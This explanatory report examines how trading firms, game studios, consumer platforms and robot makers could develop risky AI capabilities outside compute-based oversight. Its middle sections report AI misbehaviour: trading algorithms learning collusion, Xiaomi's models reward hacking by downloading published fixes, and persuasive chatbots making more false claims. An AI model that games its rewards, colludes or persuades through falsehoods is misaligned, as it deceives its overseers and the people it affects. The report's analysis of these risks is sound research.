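On 6 May 2010 a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the investor's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop when high-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few lasting buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than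 they sold.

The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and a few shares traded at one cent. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

A software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. Its technicians had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new program started an old one. The old program no longer counted the shares it had bought, so it didn't stop when an order was filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

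Neither program used machine learning, so no measure of training compute would have flagged them. The investor's software followed a one-line rule, and Knight's was a discarded tool. With machine learning, an algorithm could also find a harmful strategy that nobody wrote.

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested for one such strategy in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few informed traders learn an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. Other participants trade at random, and a market-maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. An informed trader who trades heavily pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit for all the informed traders. They all earn more if they all trade less, but each has an incentive to trade slightly more than the rest.

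Each informed trader was a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a running estimate, Q, of how profitable each action is in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q available next)

Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and ρ sets the weight it gives future profit. It occasionally tries a random action. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

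Dou, Goldstein and Ji compared the algorithms' profit with two benchmarks, using

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The algorithms settled well above zero, and they got there in two different ways. When there was little random trading, each could tell from the price that a rival had traded too hard. It answered with heavy trading of its own for a while, and then both went back to holding back. Human cartels punish cheats in much the same way.

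When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms could infer too little from the price for that to work, but they still earned more than competitive profits because of a flaw in how they learned. If heavy trading did badly through bad luck, an algorithm lowered its estimate of that strategy and stopped trying it, so it never discovered the mistake. It did correct estimates that were too high because of good luck, since it kept repeating those actions. Over time the algorithms drifted towards cautious trading, and because they all shared this bias, they all profited. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less liquid, and prices reflected the true value less well.

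This is good evidence that collusion needs neither intent nor a sophisticated model, but much weaker evidence about real markets. The simulated traders met the same few rivals over an enormous number of rounds, under rules that never changed. Real firms face more competitors, and they usually train on historical data, which can't react to what the algorithm does. The worrying case would be a market in which several large firms used similar learning methods and retrained on each other's behaviour.

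### What financial supervisors ask about

Supervisors have designed their rules to prevent failures like Knight's. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, also requires the people who design trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. Exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast.

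European rules cover the algorithms in more detail. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm must tell its supervisor that it trades by algorithm. It must test each algorithm before using it, check that the algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. It must also assess its systems every year. The supervisor can demand a description of the firm's strategies and the limits on them.

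These duties apply to algorithms that send orders or decide what to trade. They don't require a firm to report how much compute it used to train a model, what data it used, or what else the model can do. A language model that helps analysts write code sends no orders, so it may never come up in an inspection. A firm may also keep its research cluster in a separate company from its registered broker.

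Even rules about trading are hard to apply to learned collusion. Competition law generally depends on evidence of an agreement between firms, and the main American rules on market manipulation depend on evidence of intent or recklessness. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's experiments, the algorithms learned to collude without any agreement or intent. A supervisor who tested two firms' algorithms separately could find that each passed every check and still miss collusion that appears only when they trade against each other.

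## What could a game studio build?

Game companies have more everyday uses for general AI than trading firms do. A studio might want characters that hold a conversation, agents that test its games and tools that write its code, and one large language model could help with all three. The Shanghai studio miHoYo plans to build such a model itself.

### What miHoYo has announced and what it has

miHoYo makes Genshin Impact and Honkai: Star Rail, role-playing games that are free to download and earn money by selling characters. In May 2026 its co-founder and president, Liu Wei, told a recruitment event in Beijing that the company would spend up to 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) on AI over three years. That figure is a ceiling, as Inven Global's *HoYoverse to Invest $16 Billion Over Next three Years* points out, and outsiders may never learn the real total because miHoYo is private and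 publishes little about its finances. Liu Wei said that if the project failed he would accept it as "a big firework".

In September, miHoYo founder Liu Wei told students in Shanghai that he hoped the company would join the first tier of Chinese language-model developers within two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *米哈游创始人刘伟：希望在2-3年内进入国产大模型第一梯队* (2026). The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best public American ones, so a studio that reached this tier would be close to the frontier.

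The May presentation also covered how to design communication, computing and data together in a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips. It is unclear whether miHoYo has such a cluster running. If it does, and the chips are as fast and as well used as those assumed above for the trading firm XTX, it could do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

a day. That would take it past Europe's 10²⁵ threshold in 29 days and past the American 10²⁶ threshold in about 289. A Chinese company may have to make do with slower chips, which would lengthen both times.

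Money is less of an obstacle. High-Flyer's initial research budget for DeepSeek was about 3 billion yuan, according to 中国企业家杂志's *“溃败”之后，“大伟哥”再投1000亿* (2026), so miHoYo's ceiling is more than thirty times as high. Like High-Flyer's founder, Liu Wei has no outside shareholders to persuade. But the business that has to pay for the work is weakening, with Genshin Impact's mobile revenue falling from about $1.56 billion in 2022 to $514 million in 2024.

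miHoYo's existing AI work is more modest. In September 2024 a subsidiary registered a language model called Glossa with the Chinese authorities, for use in game production. The company has filed more than 30 trademark applications for the word 无用 ("useless"), which fans take to be the name of its next model. In April 2026 it let players converse freely with Pam, the train conductor in Honkai: Star Rail, and they had more than 60 million exchanges with the character in a week. Its developers have also shown a coding agent that reads a game's logs, works out why the game is running slowly and fixes it. None of these is a released general model that outsiders could compare with DeepSeek's. miHoYo was also an early investor in the Chinese AI developer MiniMax and has been a customer since 2023, so some of its products may depend on models it didn't train.

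### GameScaling and other models that play from the screen

miHoYo's researchers have released models that play games. In October 2026 they and university collaborators published GameScaling, a set of eight open-weight models with between 800 million and 27 billion parameters (TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026)). Each model receives the current picture on the screen, a few recent ones and its own previous actions. It produces a short series of key presses and mouse movements, the game responds, and the cycle repeats.

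*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that handle images as well as text, and continued its pretraining on up to 1,600 hours of recordings of people playing 80 games. The recordings included the players' actions but not their goals.

In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three of the GameScaling models against Script2Play, a model they built at the game company Roblox and Pennsylvania State University. The table gives average scores on five 3D games, where higher is better. The figures for the general models come from the benchmark's creators.

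| Model | Game-play training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Script2Play, 4 billion parameters | 150 hours, generated by software | 0.640 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None listed | 0.473 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | None listed | 0.463 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | None listed | 0.412 |
| GameScaling, 9 billion | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.361 |
| GameScaling, 0.8 billion | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.168 |
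| GameScaling, 2 billion | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.135 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 397 billion | None listed | 0.106 |

The 9-billion-parameter GameScaling model scored more than three times as high as a Qwen3.5 model over forty times its size, so the game training clearly helped. But its performance was uneven, with scores of 0.780 at shooting monsters and 0.083 on an obstacle course. It also trailed general models from three frontier labs, although the benchmark paused each game while the models generated their responses, which helps slow models.

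Script2Play's training needed no human players. A coding agent wrote 41 small Roblox games and, for each, a scripted expert that could read hidden information such as the enemies' exact positions. The researchers kept only the runs in which the expert succeeded, and added similar scripted play from Minecraft. They then trained the model to choose the expert's action from the instruction and the picture alone, by minimising the average of

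−log π(a | g, o),

where π is the probability the model gives to the expert's action a, g is the instruction and o is the picture. Training took 8,000 steps of 384 examples. If each example is about 1,000 tokens long, that comes to 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.1 × 10⁹), or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Europe's systemic-risk threshold. Any studio with a game engine and a good coding agent could try the same thing.

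miHoYo followed GameScaling in November with an agent called Gamer. It looks at the screen five times a second and has no access to the game's code (Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*). 松本 (2026), in *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開。AIがゲーム画面を見てキーボード＆マウスを操作*, describes how the team trained it. They took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had it imitate tens of thousands of hours of play. They then added explanations of why the player took each action, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the agent played for itself. On two side quests from Honkai: Star Rail that it hadn't trained on, Gamer reached 80.0% and 83.6% of the intermediate goals. It won 49.7% of attempts at seven mini-games, against 17.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The team suggests using it to check that quests still work after an update.

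The most capable of these agents is probably Lumine 2, from December. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, and then the story of an expansion that was not in its training data. It ran in real time on a single consumer graphics card that was also running the game. Its failures now came mostly from poor memory and difficulty learning on the spot, rather than from poor control of the mouse and keyboard. Its weights, training data and recipe are public, so a studio could build on them.

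### Does skill at games carry over to other software?

A game-playing agent and an agent that does office work have nearly the same interface. The office agent in *SCALECUA* (2026), for example, receives screenshots and responds by clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. ByteDance researchers used this similarity in *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), where a single format for keyboard and mouse actions let them train one model on operating systems, websites and games together.

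Games are also a good place for an agent to practise, because it can fail thousands of times with almost no harm, whereas repeated mistakes in real work, such as sending wrong invoices, would do damage. Every game has its own look, rules and controls, which the agent has to work out from the screen, and the software can check whether the agent reached its goal.

There is good evidence that skill carries over from one game to another if the training is varied enough. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 518 browser games and tested it on 50 others. Its average progress through the tasks in those 50 games rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. Training on one game helps much less. An AI that had learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft got no better at other games, according to Kaneko (2026, *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*). When Liu and colleagues left shooting games out of the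 training mix, their model scored zero on the shooting test.

The evidence for transfer outside games is weaker. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a robot-control model an extra stage of training on 223 hours of play from 20 games. Its successes in simulated robot tasks rose from 1,718 to 1,811 out of 2,000, though they caution that the additional training itself, rather than the games, may explain part of the gain. *D2E* likewise found that training on recorded desktop activity, including games, helped with robot tasks. *Game-RL* (Tong, 2026) found that game data improved models' general visual reasoning roughly as much as data sets of geometry problems and charts did, and that more varied games helped more.

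None of these experiments trained an agent only on games and then gave it a spreadsheet or an email account. Some skills, particularly finding a button or recovering from a wrong click, would probably transfer because the interface is shared. But knowing where to click is a small part of most office work, and an agent won't learn from a game what an invoice should contain.

General ability seems to transfer to games at least as well as game skill transfers to other tasks. On a set of Minecraft tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 74.3%, both on a low reasoning setting, while Script2Play, which was trained on Minecraft, succeeded 69.6% of the time. This makes a game studio less likely to be the first to build a dangerous computer-using agent. Gamer's lead over GPT-6.1-Sol on miHoYo's mini-games suggests that a studio could still get ahead in narrow areas,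 perhaps where timing matters.

### Which dangers are plausible?

A computer-using agent could do harm without being able to hack anything. Some websites try to tell people from bots partly by how they move the mouse, and an agent that had imitated thousands of hours of human play might pass as a person. Someone could use it to open accounts in bulk or run scams through ordinary software. If it ran on one consumer graphics card, as Lumine 2 does, a criminal could afford many copies. Breaking into a well-defended network takes knowledge of code and security flaws, which an agent doesn't get from playing from the screen.

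miHoYo's plans for its programmers' tools are closer to the capabilities that frontier labs worry about. According to Inven Global, the company wants agents with the authority to change a codebase directly. It also wants AI to find bottlenecks in its own model training and write the low-level code that runs on the chips. That would be a limited form of automated AI research, and similar to what IQuest has already done. A coding agent that good could probably find security flaws as well.

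A studio could also plausibly build persuasive companions, and it has unusual advantages in doing so. It has characters that people already love, millions of players to talk to them, and a business that depends on players' attachment. Liu Wei has said he wants a model that understands emotions. Anuttacon, the AI company that miHoYo's co-founder Cai Haoyu started in 2023, has published a simulation in which 100 AI characters live through ten virtual years together. A studio could learn from conversations with players which replies keep people talking or spending, and a model trained on that might become good at persuasion in general.

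So far the results are unimpressive. miHoYo's companion program *Olivia Lin* closed seven weeks after its launch in July 2026, and Anuttacon shut its chatbot, AnuNeko, the same month. In the best-known story about Pam, it was the player who persuaded the conductor, after hundreds of messages, to agree that another character was his girlfriend. Sixty million exchanges in a week show that a studio can reach a lot of people, but they don't measure its influence on them. The law is also uneven. California's rules for companion chatbots exempt game characters that can talk only about their game, which probably wouldn't cover a character that chats as freely as Pam.

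Training on games can't plausibly teach a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. A game agent built on Qwen keeps some of Qwen's chemistry knowledge, but training on millions of key presses won't add to it. A studio would get that capability only by training or adopting a strong general model.

### A new AI developer or an unnoticed skill?

A game studio that trains a large general model becomes an ordinary AI developer that also sells games. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens the recent entry of three Chinese companies to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. The South Korean studio NCSoft also released its own language models in 2023, and its subsidiary NC AI later joined a government programme to build national models. Inven Global used NC AI's technology to translate its article on miHoYo.

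Companies like these are fairly easy to notice because they recruit publicly, register models and want customers to know about them. The existing thresholds apply to them as to any other developer, with the same weaknesses.

The harder case is a game agent that picks up a risky skill nobody was looking for, which could happen gradually. A studio might train an agent to play its games, then reward it for finding glitches, such as a way to duplicate a valuable item. Later it might give the agent access to the source code and internal tools so that it can explain and fix the glitches. The agent would then be practising something close to security research, but the studio's tests would still measure finished quests and bugs found.

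Other companies could also develop agents with broad skills by a different route. General Intuition, which grew out of the clip-sharing service Medal, trains agents on recorded game clips and intends to use them outside games, including in drones. Because it is deliberately aiming for broad skills, it has more reason than a game studio to test for them.

A studio could build an agent of this kind unnoticed, but for now it would probably be weaker than the coding and computer-using agents that frontier labs already sell. European law would probably not cover it. Even if an agent built on Qwen were too general for the Commission's exclusion of game-playing models, the studio's post-training would use far less than the threshold of a third of the compute used to train Qwen. That would remain true if the agent later learned to do much more than play games.

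## What could recommendation and consumer platforms build?

Meituan, which delivers food, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, are the DoorDash and Apple in The Information's comparison. Unlike miHoYo, they have already released large general models. The social platform Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, has built one too. Companies like these also run recommenders, the models that choose what each user sees next. The worry about a typical recommender is its influence over people, since it can't write code or explain chemistry.

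### Three consumer companies with general models

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro came out in April 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.02 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model card gives 42 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute before post-training was

6 × (4.2 × 10¹⁰) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about two-thirds of Europe's threshold for systemic risk and a fifteenth of California's threshold.

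Meituan went further with *LongCat-2.0*, whose model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. These figures imply slightly over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so the model probably just passes the European threshold. The European Commission treats posting weights to a public repository as a way of placing a model on the market. If the estimate is right and the release counts as commercial, Meituan was required to notify the Commission.

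Meituan trained the model entirely on specialised AI chips, presumably Chinese ones given American export controls, instead of the usual graphics chips. It trained its earlier model, LongCat-Flash, which had about 27 billion active parameters, on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The company's largest known training run has therefore roughly tripled in size.

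Xiaohongshu's capabilities are harder to judge. Its dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The model is the lightest of three in its family. The participating companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and the organisers marked the answers (InternetUA (2026), *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*). Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly forbade human help. An American investor reported that four other models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems informally, so the score places dots-note-3.0 alongside other strong models but not ahead of them.

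Chen gives no parameter or token count for dots-note-3.0. The company's last model with published figures, dots.llm1 from June 2025, was far smaller than Meituan's or Xiaomi's.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu dots.llm1 | 14 billion | 11.2 trillion | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| Meituan LongCat-Flash | About 27 billion | More than 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
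| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | About 48 billion | More than 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

These are strong models. In Meituan's tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, against reported scores of 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the next model from the phone maker Xiaomi, led all open-weight models on the tester Artificial Analysis's index when it appeared in September 2026. It tied with Grok 4.7, released the same day by xAI, which is on most lists of frontier labs.

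### How Xiaomi trained a model to reproduce security flaws

Xiaomi went from MiMo-V2.5-Pro to MiMo-V2.6-Pro in five months, largely by expanding reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, describes training on programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity tasks made up only 4% of the mix. In each, the model received a real program and a description of a known flaw, and had to construct an input that crashed the program.

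Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the reward had to exclude crashes the model caused by luck. Xiaomi rewarded the model only if an automatic error report showed the right type of crash in the right function. A simple text comparison could check this, so the company could run the test cheaply at great scale. The report calls triggering a specific crash a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies developing working attacks.

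| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 40.0 | 94.0 | Not given |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws from bug reports) | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench (progress through the stages of an attack) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (building working attacks) | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Xiaomi repaired faulty tasks in CyberGym before using it, so its score of 94.0 isn't comparable with IQuest-Q1's 84.5. In the other rows, the model is still clearly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at turning a flaw into an attack. But the improvement over MiMo-V2.5-Pro is very large, and pretraining compute rose by only 11%. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gain, because Xiaomi also added an earlier stage of training on agents' work. Either way, a regulator watching pretraining compute would have seen almost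 no change.

Post-training compute is hard to estimate precisely, even from a report as detailed as Xiaomi's. Xiaomi ran 30 rounds of reinforcement learning, each on roughly 3 billion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.5% of pretraining compute. This estimate leaves out discarded attempts, the models that graded the work, and the extra training stage, for which Xiaomi gives no token count.

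The $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on the reinforcement learning suggests a much higher ceiling on its compute. At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, that could buy up to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the pretraining compute would take MiMo-V2.6-Pro past the European threshold. An outsider can't tell whether the model exceeds it.

Xiaomi also released about 1,000 of its cybersecurity tasks, its training software and a small model with 9 billion parameters. It made the small model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 77 billion tokens of MiMo's output, which took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This training raised the score on Xiaomi's in-house test of reproducing flaws from 5.7 to 31.3, and reinforcement learning on the released tasks then raised it to 47.0. The test resembles the training tasks, so the scores overstate the improvement. Still, a company with no security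 researchers could now follow the same method.

### What safety testing did they publish?

Xiaomi has published very little about safety for models of this strength. Its card for MiMo-V2.5-Pro lists safety among the subjects for which the company trained specialised teacher models, but gives no safety results. The *MiMo-V2.6* report covers training methods much as a frontier lab's report would, but has no section on misuse. It presents five sets of hacking scores as achievements and doesn't discuss whether the model refuses to attack a real target.

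The report does discuss reward hacking at length, where a model earns its reward by cheating. Early versions of MiMo sometimes downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of working out their own. Xiaomi had another agent search the training environments for ways to cheat, removed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found none. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts. This is useful safety work, though its main purpose was to make the training succeed.

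The LongCat-2.0 model card reports no safety tests. In it, Meituan warns that it has not evaluated the model for every use and tells developers to assess its safety themselves. By contrast, in 2025 Meituan published LongCat-Flash's scores on harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy. The Olympiad announcement for dots-note-3.0 included a mathematics score, which indicates strong reasoning but does not measure the model's ability to help with weapons or hacking.

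The companies may well have done more than they published. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. The standard for that assessment mostly concerns political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so passing it would reveal little about whether a model can help build an attack. METR found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and none of these three companies is among them.

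Open weights make testing after release less useful. Xiaomi stopped offering MiMo-V2.5-Pro through its own service on 21 October, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them, and people could also keep running downloaded copies of MiMo-V2.6-Pro if somebody discovered a dangerous ability in it next year.

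### How a generative recommender works

An older recommender takes one user and one item at a time, along with thousands of statistics about both, and estimates the chance of a click. A generative recommender treats a user's history as a language model treats a sentence. The sequence might run: cooking video, watched to the end; football clip, skipped; knife advertisement, clicked. The model learns to predict what comes next by minimising the average of

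−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the user's past items and actions, and p is the probability the model gives to the one that actually followed.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's version, which has 1.5 trillion parameters and raised the main measure in live tests by 12.4% on a platform with billions of users. The model improved predictably as the researchers increased its training compute a thousandfold, to about that of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Earlier recommenders had tended to stop improving with more compute, so this result gave platforms a reason to build much bigger ones.

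Most of a large recommender's parameters are usually in a table with an entry for each item or user attribute. The model looks up only the few entries it needs, so a trillion-parameter recommender can take far less computation than a trillion-parameter language model.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, has replaced much of its older recommendation system with a model called OneRec. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that each video gets a sequence of three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. Similar videos share some of their codes. The model generates the codes of the next video to show, and reinforcement learning trains it to favour videos that a separate model predicts the user will enjoy. When OneRec handled a quarter of Kuaishou's requests, users spent 0.54% more time in the main app and 1.24% more in a lighter version.

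A later version has up to 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on as many as 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act excludes ordinary recommenders regardless of size.

That exclusion is getting harder to apply. In late 2025 Kuaishou released OpenOneRec, which adds video codes to the vocabulary of a Qwen language model. The resulting model can recommend a video and discuss it, so it is a general model as well as a recommender.

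### Can a feed change what people think?

A recommender's influence on opinion is hard to measure because people choose whom to follow and the feed responds to their behaviour. Researchers therefore need to change some people's feeds at random.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked feeds on X without the platform's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 American users and gave them a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and up other people's, while control groups saw their feeds in the usual order.

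Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it about 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare shifts of this size to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The study is good evidence that the order of posts affects feelings over ten days, but it didn't test votes or whether the change lasted.

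A much larger experiment found nothing similar. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting users with chronological ones. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and lasted three months around the 2020 election. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge didn't measurably change.

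Bagchi and colleagues replied in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed may have been unusually benign. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) offers another explanation. Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. People who try the ranked feed start following accounts it shows them, and they keep following them afterwards. If that is right, experiments that remove a ranking algorithm are a poor measure of the effects of introducing it.

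None of these studies tested a recommender whose owner was trying to change opinions. Platforms normally tune their feeds for engagement, and any political effect is a by-product. An owner with a political goal could probably shift opinions more, although users and journalists might notice.

### Persuasion by conversation

A platform with a language model can also talk to its users. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

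The most persuasive set-up moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. In a follow-up to some of the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising usually moves people by a point or two at most.

Training for persuasion mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.6 points, while post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one method, a model wrote several replies and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most persuasive. With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Pretraining the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so persuasion is an ability that compute thresholds would miss.

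The study gives less cause for alarm about personal data, which people often regard as a platform's special advantage. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point to their persuasive effect. The models persuaded people mainly by packing in factual claims, and the most persuasive models made more false claims. However, the tailoring relied only on survey answers, and a platform with years of someone's clicks might do better.

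### Do small effects matter at this scale?

A tiny effect on each user can add up to a large one across a platform's audience. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that the reminder directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, or one for every thousand people who saw it. They attributed another 280,000 to its influence on those people's friends. For comparison, about 43,000 votes across three states decided the 2020 presidential election.

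The comparison is limited evidence that a platform could change an election. Extra voters spread across the country would mostly live in places where the result wasn't close, and a neutral reminder would bring out supporters of both sides. To change the result, a platform would need to favour one side in closely contested places, without the other side responding. A two-point shift on a scale of feelings may also not change any votes.

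Persuasion by conversation also depends on people being willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, but few users would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about tax with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up because it is hard to get people to talk to a chatbot.

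Users of consumer platforms already open the app every day, and many talk to its assistant. This makes a large platform a more plausible source of mass persuasion than a start-up with a better model but a smaller audience. Whether it could sway an election is unsettled, because nobody has run the unethical experiment of having a platform secretly favour one side for months.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

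The EU supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law separate from the AI Act. The law's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Designation doesn't depend on training compute or type of model. Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu have most of their users in China, and those users don't count toward the threshold.

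A designated platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. The term, which has a different meaning in the AI Act, here covers illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to health, children or wellbeing. The platform must examine how its recommender contributes to these risks, then take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also assess the risks again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

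The platform must pay for an independent audit every year and offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. The Commission can demand an explanation of how the recommender works, and approved researchers can apply for internal data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its recommender, was addictive.

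All these powers concern what a service does to its users. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities instead tests the model by itself, often with its safeguards removed, to find the worst it can do. For example, the evaluator might give it a vulnerable program and see whether it can build an attack. An auditor under the Digital Services Act could approve a platform's work on elections and child safety without running such a test on its language model.

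Capability tests would be just as poor a substitute for the audit, because a recommender's influence depends on its users, its content and the goal its owner sets. Testing the model in isolation would reveal little. The experiment with X users is closer to what a regulator would need. Approved researchers can ask for the results of experiments a platform has already run, but they have no legal right to make it run a new one.

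Both laws apply when a large platform builds a general model into its service. Under a recital in the AI Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, regulators should presume that the platform has met the corresponding AI Act duties if it already manages the model's risks under the Digital Services Act. The presumption doesn't hold if significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Help with a cyberattack on somebody else's network could well be such a risk, but someone would first have to test for it.

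## What could a robotics company build?

A robot model controls motors, so its mistakes can break things and hurt people directly, whereas a recommender can affect people only through a screen. Robot makers answer to more safety regulators than most AI developers do. But these regulators examine the machine, and the model that controls it is increasingly a separate product.

### How robot models work

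Most recent robot models are vision-language-action models. The developer starts with a model that takes in images and text and produces text, then extends it to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. The company started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, and added an 860-million-parameter network, called an action expert, to generate the movements.

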